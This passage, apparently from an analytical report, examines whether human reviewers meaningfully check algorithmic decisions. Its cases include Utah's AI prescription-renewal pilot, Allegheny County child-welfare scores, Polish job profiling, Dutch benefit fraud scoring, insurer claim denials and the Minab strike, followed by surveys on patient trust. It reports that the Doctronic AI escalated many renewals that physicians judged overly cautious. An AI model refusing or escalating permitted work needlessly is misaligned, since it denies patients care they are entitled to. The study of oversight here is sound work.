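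Results from the first five months, all from the first phase, came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and thought 31% of the escalations overly cautious, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress. So out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a physician would not have made, and escalated about nine that it could have approved. According to an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most.

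According to the summary quoted by Human Progress, at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals, so both disagreed in 3%. If the 91% counts individual reviews, two physicians who each disagreed independently 9% of the time would both disagree in less than 1% of cases. Their objections seem to have clustered on the same renewals, which suggests that something was wrong with those renewals and that the physicians weren't just being too strict.

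How officials count agreement between physicians and the AI could decide when oversight loosens. Utah has since approved pilots with several other companies, including one in October 2026 for Nolla Health's AI, which diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the general rules for such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a case that it had to stop. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients and its second runs up to the 500th. Doctronic's pilot has different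 criteria, but whether its results would pass a 95% test depends on which of the two ways of counting agreement is used.

Agreement is also a risky measure of safety, because automation bias increases it. Suppose 10 of every 100 prescriptions are wrong, and physicians accept half of the wrong ones because the AI has already recommended them. Agreement is then 95%, and the pilot passes. The figure would be more accurate if physicians decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. In Doctronic's case, the reviewers also worked for the company, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

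### Who is liable in Utah

Utah's agreements are unusually explicit about who pays if a patient is harmed. Patients can still sue. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI, or insure itself, and Doctronic has agreed to protect the state's agencies from any claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from limiting the company's liability for harm that the AI causes. Doctronic seems content to be liable, and its Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk."

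Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the state says in its list of questions and answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI simply by being the named prescriber. The promise covers only physicians who have no direct contact with the patient or with other health workers. On that wording, a physician who telephoned a patient about a doubtful renewal would lose the protection. The clause therefore gives the most protection to the physicians who do the least, though there is a reasonable case for holding anyone who actually treats a patient to the usual standards.

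Once most renewals go out unreviewed, the named physician will neither control nor know about a particular renewal. A court could still hold the physician liable, but the licensing authorities, who are best placed to question a doctor's reasoning, have agreed not to act. The patient's own doctor may not be able to explain the renewal either. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell the doctor who first prescribed the drug (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), although the renewal does enter a shared medication record.

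In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. This is too pessimistic about liability, at least in Utah, where the companies must insure themselves and patients can sue them. The letter's point about professional discipline is stronger. A board can take away a doctor's licence, and fear of this may make doctors more careful. The state can end a company's agreement at any time, which is a serious threat to the company but doesn't single out anyone in it who made a bad decision.

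The state says that a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. If the named prescriber had chosen the rules for when the AI must escalate, and could defend them, that physician could answer for the rules as well as for individual cases. Responsibility could then be clearer than in most hospitals. A physician who only lent their name to a protocol written by the company would be much closer to Elish's moral crumple zone.

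### Missing evidence on trust and accountability

These studies cover about 600,000 patients and measure accuracy and workload well, but they contain hardly any evidence on trust. PRAIM recorded how often radiologists accepted warnings, which measures reliance rather than trust. Its ethics committee waived individual consent, so there is no count of how many women would have agreed to AI-supported screening. Beede and colleagues did ask nurses what they thought, and learned things that accuracy figures would not have shown. Doctronic plans to survey patients in its third phase, but only about satisfaction, and patients may be satisfied with a five-minute renewal whether or not it was safe.

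The results contain even less evidence about accountability. The screening trials counted cancers, recalls and readings, but did not test who would have to explain a missed cancer or whether anyone would accept the explanation. Eisemann and colleagues say that the legal implications still need assessment before AI replaces one of the two readers. In Utah, Doctronic must give the state a final report on any harm to patients, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end. That report would be useful evidence, but it depends on patients noticing harm and tracing it to the AI. For example, a patient whose blood pressure drug has gradually become unsuitable may never connect a fall at home with a renewal that no physician read.

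## Records of officials and reviewers who sign off algorithmic decisions

The screening trials and the Utah pilot recorded little about who had to answer for a mistake. Court cases, official inquiries and journalists' investigations record more, because they usually begin when somebody demands an answer. These cases come from outside hospitals, and in most of them the software gave a score or a recommendation instead of deferring. But they test the same hope that a person at the end of the process will catch the software's mistakes.

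### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used county records on a family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If any child in the family scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker who wanted to close such a case needed a supervisor's approval. The tool showed no score for 7.5% of calls, because it had too little information on those families.

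The county later discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries in a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers investigated 66% of the families with a mandatory label, so they rejected about a third of the labels. They rejected more, 43%, when the label was a mistake. That increase is better evidence of good judgement than the overall rate, which a worker could match by rejecting a third of the labels at random.

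The hotline workers were more successful with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the hotline workers were apparently finding families who needed help.

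They did this without ignoring the tool. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but they investigated 71% of the families with the highest correct scores, up from 58%. The share of investigated families who received new services rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had other information. They heard the call and could open the county's records, where a family's history was still correct when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study could not test these explanations and does not report how long workers spent on each call.

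The result is a little weaker than it first looks. Workers still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken label, more than the 45% they investigated overall. But most of the scoring errors were small, so many of those families may have deserved a visit anyway. The "correct" score was also only the same model's estimate from better data. Some of that data may have changed after the call, for example if a different adult turned out to be the suspected abuser, though De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

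The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without realising that the tool was faulty, much as the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study saw wrong advice without recognising a malfunction. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But workers might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records.

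The tool judged a family by its highest-scoring child. Scores of 18 to 20, which triggered a mandatory label, covered the top 15% of children, so if siblings' scores were independent, a family with four children would have a 48% chance of getting the label. Siblings' scores are surely similar, which makes the real effect smaller, but large families still faced more scrutiny under this rule. The rule may be right, because one child in danger is reason enough to visit, but it is a value choice about which families the county should investigate, and a hotline worker looking at a single number could easily overlook it.

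The county disclosed the fault, a step De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon. They do not report whether anyone was held accountable for the wrong scores.

### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, with the total deciding the profile, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. A question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open-ended but had 22 fixed answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Those in the third, rated furthest from finding work, were less likely to get help in practice.

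The clerk saw the profile and could change it, but reportedly did so in under 1% of cases. Critics have blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was more objective.

A low override rate can mean that the review is a formality or that the software is rarely wrong. If the software had been wrong about 1 person in 200, a perfect clerk would have changed only 0.5% of profiles. Such accuracy is unlikely in Poland, given the job centres' own opinion of the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks who thought so little of the profiles would probably have changed more of them if they had felt free to.

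The override rate also leaves out what clerks did before the software calculated a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that using the software took a good deal of discretion. A clerk who thought a single mother needed a training course could interpret her answers in the way most likely to qualify her. The statistics would then show that the clerk had accepted the computer's decision. This might have helped her, but it would also have made it harder to find out who had really decided.

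The hidden value choice was whether scarce help should go to people nearly ready to work or to those in the most difficulty. *Changing social citizenship* says that unknown experts set the rules, which the government kept secret, and that officials presented a change in people's social rights as a technical improvement. The government had a reasonable case for change. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics of the old system complained that clerks had too much discretion, that policies differed between regions, and that better-skilled people got preferential treatment. A points system could have fixed some of these problems, but people couldn't check whether it had because the rules were secret.

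In the end, no one had to defend the points. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and called for a right of appeal against the profile. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The court left open whether the choice of data was fair, and the government then scrapped the system.

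### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores, a process somewhat like deferral. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that these officials received no explanation for the high scores.

Joan Pell's radiologist did not receive an explanation either, but had the image, which contained most of the information needed to decide the case. The Dutch official had the family's file and knew that a computer had flagged the family as suspicious. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official who thought this unfair could not correct for it without knowing that it had raised the score.

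Better information might not have been enough, because the repayment rules were harsh. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs often had to return the entire benefit, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019, so an official who found a small paperwork mistake and believed it was honest had little room for leniency.

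It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the software. Many of the families came under suspicion another way, when officials investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency. There also seems to be no good figure for how often officials cleared a family the software had selected.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the courts. The government formally took responsibility by resigning the next month. The data protection regulator found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The affair fits Thompson's problem of many hands better than Elish's moral crumple zone, because many institutions were at fault and the officials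 who reviewed the files did not take most of the blame.

### Doctors who sign insurers' denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Its PxDx software compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, whose signature made the denial official. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

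At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly 14 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna could presumably have afforded 14 doctors, so the 1.2 seconds reflects how much the company valued a review. Under many state insurance laws, a doctor is expected to review such denials, and signing one in about a second comes close to agency laundering.

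Cigna called the report misleading. It said PxDx was simple sorting software that covered mostly low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because patients had already received the treatment. This is a fair point about medical harm, but those patients could still get an unexpected bill. ProPublica also described an internal estimate that adding one nerve test to the system would save $2.4 million a year. Weighing that saving against patients' bills was a value choice that neither the patients nor their doctors could see when a denial arrived.

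The lawsuits over nH Predict concern decisions that matter more to patients' health. The software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* in November 2023 that the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed program to deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, privately run insurance for older Americans. Humana, another insurer, faced a similar suit the following month. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only guides staff and does not decide coverage.

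The most publicized accusation is that the software is wrong 90% of the time. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that the company reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may well be much lower than 90%. It could still be high, because very ill patients may not appeal even when they would win.

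The value of human review depends on whether reviewers are free to disagree with the software. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay. If the target applied to an employee's average, the employee could have given one patient extra days only by cutting another patient's stay short. An employee with such a target can read the whole file, disagree with the software, and still have a strong reason to follow it.

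No court has decided whether these accusations are true. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 but let those for breach of contract continue. The company has since had to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry. This information should be useful whichever side it favours, because it may show how often employees departed from the prediction and what happened to those who did.

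### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other counts are higher. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. US military records still listed it as a military site.

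Press accounts disagree about how much the AI contributed. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among Maven's recommended targets and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

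*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, citing former military officials and other unnamed sources. They said that the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had failed to notice the school or record it in the database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. On this view, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software that compares old and new images could have flagged the changes.

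The two accounts are compatible. People could have left an error in the database, Maven could have passed it on, and reviewers could have trusted the result because it came from a sophisticated system. Albergotti's article also appeared in March, months before the most detailed reports about Maven. By contrast, the IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the AI's role, since the article's own summary lists old intelligence and reduced staffing as well as reliance on the AI.

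The report most relevant to deferral comes from CNN, whose sources said the military's targeting platform contained alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years out of date. According to the version carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and approved strikes that included the one on the school. If this is right, the platform did roughly what supporters of uncertainty displays want, because it showed people with the authority to stop that its information was doubtful.

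How long anyone spent on this target is unknown. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but many people shared the work and had prepared much of it beforehand. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have checked the target in the one or two days before the strike. Former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the time operators have for such reviews is "exceedingly small". How often reviewers rejected Maven's recommendations has not been made public.

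David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is unconfirmed. The public does not know who that person was, whether they saw the alerts, or whether they would have decided differently without Maven. An internal inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

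CNN's sources also said that commanders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and said it was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may be true, but we would also expect officials to say this if no one was going to be named. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

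The value choice was how old intelligence could be before someone had to recheck it, given that rechecking slows an attack. Commanders about to start a war have good reasons to value speed, since delay can get people on their own side killed. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders made this choice for many targets at once, and someone who looked only at the school's entry would not have seen it.

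### Time, information and authority

The table compares the conditions under which people reviewed the software's output. Many entries rest on allegations or on anonymous sources.

| | Information apart from the software's output | Time for each case | Power to refuse | How often they refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The call and the family's records | Not reported | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | 34% of mandatory labels |
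| Polish job centres | The interview | Reportedly too little | Yes | Reportedly under 1% |
| Dutch tax authority | The family's file, but no reason for the score | Not known | Limited by harsh repayment rules | Not known |
| Cigna | The patient's file, reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average | Yes | Not known |
| UnitedHealth | The patient's file | Not known | Allegedly limited by targets | Not known |
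| Minab | Alerts that intelligence was old | Not known | Yes, for commanders | Not known |

Time is the easiest condition to judge. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so it made no difference what else Cigna's doctors knew or were allowed to do. But more time only helps if the reviewer has the relevant information. The Dutch officials could have spent a day on each file without discovering that nationality had raised the score.

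Information seems to help reviewers most when it comes from a source the software did not use. Allegheny's workers could open records that were right when the tool's data were wrong. If, as seems likely, the reviewers in the Minab case checked the school against the same outdated database that Maven used, their agreement added almost nothing. If a database is wrong about 10 of 1,000 sites, a reviewer who checks every site against it will approve all 10, however careful they are, while one who looks at recent photographs might catch most of them.

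This matters for hospitals too. A radiologist who opens Pell's image has independent, or nearly independent, information. A doctor who reviews an AI's summary of a patient's history has much less, because the doctor doesn't see anything the AI left out.

Almost all of these reviewers had the formal power to refuse, so that power can't explain why some reviews were good and others bad. The consequences of using it may matter more. In Allegheny County, workers had to go to a supervisor to reject a mandatory label, and they still did so in a third of cases, so a small obstacle evidently doesn't turn review into a formality. At UnitedHealth, if the accusations are right, employees who refused too often would have missed a target that required an average to stay within 1%, and they couldn't have fixed that by explaining a single case, as a worker can to a supervisor.

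The Minab case suggests that a review can fail even when the people in charge have a warning and the power to act on it. The commanders reportedly had little time, but they helped decide how much time to allow. Cigna's managers likewise chose how many claims to give each doctor. Reviewers therefore depend on the people above them for time, information and authority. If those people care more about speed or savings, they can take away any of the three and still keep a human in the loop.

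Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Allegheny County, social workers provided such a check by visiting the families, and the county recorded what they decided. Cigna's doctors would have learned little from appeals, since few patients make them. Without later checks, neither a reviewer nor a manager can tell whether a low override rate means that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking its output.

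A hospital or agency could test its reviewers by adding 50 cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to a month's work, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations but only 5% of the ordinary ones, the review is working reasonably well. If they reject 5% of both, it isn't. The fault in Allegheny County created a test like this by accident. A planned test would take staff time, and reviewers might resent it, but it would cost less than a parliamentary inquiry.

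### Why failures dominate the record

Five of the six cases in the table are failures or alleged failures, but this is weak evidence of how often human review fails, because a caseworker who rejects a bad score and closes the file rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 agencies use human review, and it works in 80 and is a formality in 20. If journalists and courts uncover 10 of the failures and researchers publish studies of 4 of the successes, 71% of the recorded cases are failures, although the real failure rate is 20%.

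Some failures also go unrecorded. A Polish jobseeker assigned the wrong profile might have gone without a training course, and most patients whose claims Cigna denied would have had no way to know how long the doctor had spent reviewing their claim. If most failures go unrecorded, the true failure rate could be higher than the recorded rate, so we can't tell from the record whether to adjust that rate up or down.

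The successful case may also be unusual. Allegheny County admitted its mistake and worked with outside researchers, and an agency this open about its software may also give its staff better conditions. An agency whose workers had followed every faulty score would have had less reason to share its data. Allegheny County's is also the only successful case, and it differs from the others in country, period, type of decision and workers' training. This is not enough to show that independent information made the difference, although De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation is plausible and fits what went wrong elsewhere.

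A fairer estimate would require choosing agencies before anyone knew how well their reviews worked. An auditor could draw 30 at random from a public register of government algorithms, run the planted-error test in each, and record how much time and information the reviewers had. This would give the first failure rate and, if the agencies differed enough, might also show which conditions matter most. Agencies that expected poor results would try to decline, so the auditor would need the legal power to make them take part.

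## Surveys and interviews with patients and clinicians

Supporters of deferral expect patients to trust an AI more when a person takes the difficult cases. The clinic studies barely tested this. Survey researchers have asked people directly, but two large American experiments seem to have opposite results. In one, people preferred AI with a doctor present, and in the other, they trusted doctors less for using AI.

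### An AI visit with or without a clinician

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 3,000 US adults in December 2024, asking them to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographed the rash and an AI gave an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis from 1 ("would not trust at all") to 5 ("would trust a great deal"). Six features of the visits varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

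| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
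| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 points |

The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern, except that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did.

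The paper reports that having a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, but the figure is in percentage points. People chose one visit from each pair, so they must have picked about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but only when measured against an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few health services would knowingly buy. Improving the AI from general-practitioner level to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. If the effects add up, which the study did not test, people would slightly prefer a general-practitioner-level AI with a clinician to a better-than-specialist AI without one.

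The descriptions specified whether a clinician was present during the visit but not what the clinician did. Some respondents may have wanted a person to check the diagnosis, and others someone they could ask about the cream. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI for each patient.

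### A doctor with or without AI

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 US adults to imagine consulting "Doctor M", who had average experience, about moderate symptoms. They randomly gave each person one of four descriptions of the doctor. Participants then used five-point scales to rate their intention to seek help from Doctor M and their trust in the doctor as a person and as a professional. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

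| What people read about Doctor M | Intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI to a moderate extent | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Chen and Cui compared the two groups whose doctor used AI with the other two and reported effects of −0.45 on the intention to seek help, −0.40 on trust in the doctor as a professional and −0.33 on trust in the doctor as a person. These effects are standardised, not distances on the 0-to-1 scale, and amount to drops of about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points on the original five-point scales. The aversion was similar across age, gender, education and political party, but weaker among people who often used AI themselves.

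Part of the gap comes from the comparison with a doctor who explicitly avoided AI, which few real doctors advertise. People's intention to seek help was about 0.7 points lower for a doctor who used AI than for one whose description didn't mention it. The descriptions also gave ChatGPT as the example of AI, so people may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot.

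A similar experiment that did not single out ChatGPT found a smaller effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated the doctors' trustworthiness 3.88 out of 5 on average when the advertisement did not mention AI and 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Willingness to make an appointment was also lower, at 3.16 compared with 3.61. Trustworthiness was still only 3.66 when the doctor used AI just for administration, so fear of a wrong diagnosis can't be the whole explanation.

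The apparent conflict between the two large experiments disappears once we look at what each one compared:

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between visits | Not tested | Preferred | Less preferred |
| Chen and Cui | Trusted more | Trusted less | Not tested |

Together, these studies suggest that people trust a doctor alone most, a doctor with AI somewhat less, and AI alone least. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) cites earlier evidence for the same ranking.

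Whether deferral raises trust therefore depends partly on what it replaces. A rural clinic with only an AI booth would probably gain trust if it began referring patients with doubtful rashes to a doctor. If radiologists at Joan Pell's hospital had previously read every image unaided, the hospital could lose trust by introducing the software, even though the software defers to them.

The loss may be smaller for a doctor whom patients already know. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports focus groups in which most participants said their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Nobody had any history with Doctor M, so a single sentence about AI could strongly affect people's opinion of that doctor. But the focus groups asked people to predict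 their own reactions, and people may not want to admit that they would think less of a doctor they like.

### Whether the doctor judges first

Patients also seem to care how a doctor uses AI. Schaffernak ran two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people, who imagined four consultations about their eyes. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The larger experiment varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the images or only after making an independent assessment. The table shows average trust in the doctor's decisions in that experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

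| What the AI did | Doctor saw it with the images | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Average trust was 5.17 when the doctor did not use AI. Trust fell only when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own judgement. Having the AI highlight features raised trust in this experiment and made no significant difference in the other experiment, so a doctor's use of AI does not always reduce trust.

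This is more encouraging than Chen and Cui's result, perhaps because the descriptions involved a specialised tool and explained how the doctor used it. The participants were also unusually young for patients, with an average age of about 25. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust. It averaged 5.38 when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the images and 5.54 without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

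In their written answers, many participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor, and the experiments on automation bias support that worry. Patients may feel reassured if the doctor makes a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, but this step may give little protection, since it did not help people resist wrong advice in the heart-sound trial.

Selective prediction combines arrangements that patients like with ones they dislike. The doctor has no suggested diagnosis to follow when the software abstains, but often sees its answer with the image when it gives one, as in the least trusted version above. Germany's breast-screening software showed "normal" tags before the first reading and warnings after it.

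A doctor would probably have to tell patients about the order for it to affect their trust. Schaffernak excluded 108 of the 850 respondents to the larger survey because they could not correctly say whether the doctor had judged first, although they had just read four descriptions of the order.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Schaffernak's descriptions did not specify whether the AI agreed with the doctor. *When AI Disagrees* (2026) tested the effects of agreement and disagreement on 135 people who discussed stress management with a "doctor" simulated by a language model. At the end, the doctor offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. Agreement made the doctor's recommendation more credible, but it also made the doctor seem lazier. Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain.

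*AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (MDLinx, 2026) reports that this uncertainty was strongest among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The effects appeared only among participants who found the simulated doctor human-like. The experiment is weak evidence about hospitals because it was small and advice about stress rarely has one right answer.

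Patients who consult an AI before seeing a doctor may react calmly when the two disagree. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that patients who thought the AI and the doctor agreed tended to trust doctors more. This link may run the other way, since people who already trust their doctor may be more likely to see the two opinions as consistent. Disagreements were uncommon, and few patients sided with the AI. Most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer after the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor.

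If disagreement between doctor and AI does weaken patients' trust, it does so even when the doctor is correcting the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 5 of 100 patients and the doctor corrects 4 of those mistakes. If the doctor is open about it, those 4 patients hear two conflicting opinions and may leave less confident than the other 96, although only those 4 benefited from the doctor's check. A doctor who wants to keep patients' confidence then has a reason to go along with the AI. Another reason is that mock jurors judge doctors who contradict the AI more harshly.

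Doctors can also explain the disagreement. S. Shyam Sundar, who worked on the stress experiment, told Penn State that a doctor might say the AI's data came mostly from white, Western people and may not apply to the patient. To say that honestly, the doctor needs to know what data the developer used.

When an AI abstains, it gives no opinion that could contradict the doctor's, so deferral prevents patients from hearing conflicting opinions on the hardest cases. Hearing that the software could not assess an image might also worry them, but these studies did not test that.

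### Who should answer for a mistake

Interviews show what people want from a doctor's involvement better than rating scales do. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian university hospital, then held focus groups and interviews with 16 patients and individual interviews with 11 physicians. The study concerned a hypothetical AI that would help physicians interpret scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies.

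In the survey, 71% of patients agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% would want it in their own care. Another 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling. About half of the unsure and unwilling patients were highly concerned about losing human contact, and nearly as many about who would be accountable.

The interviewers asked patients whether they would hold the doctor, the developer or both responsible for a mistake. Patients consistently wanted medical decisions to remain a physician's responsibility. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were more forgiving of a physician's mistake than of an AI's, and they emphasised that a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened.

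The physicians accepted that they would remain responsible but objected to answering for tools they had not designed and did not control. One radiologist wanted developers to take responsibility and said the software was "not worth the money" if doctors still had to supervise everything and take the responsibility themselves. Another said the software did not make reading scans any faster.

Patients and physicians may disagree less than they seem to. Patients want someone to answer for the diagnosis, while physicians object to answering for the software. A hospital could ask the physician to explain the reading of a scan and the developer to explain why the software missed a tumour. The patient would then have two people to question, which would be worse than having one only if they blamed each other.

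Deferral partly addresses the physicians' complaint. When the software abstains, the reading is the physician's own, although the physician still doesn't control when that happens. Deferral would also address another radiologist's criticism, that software "will never say that it doesn't know".

But abstention would disappoint people who hope for help with hard cases. Patients expected AI to be useful in complex cases, and physicians saw its value in "gray zones", where they also had the least confidence in its answers. Software that abstained in those cases would reflect its limits more accurately but wouldn't help with the diagnosis.

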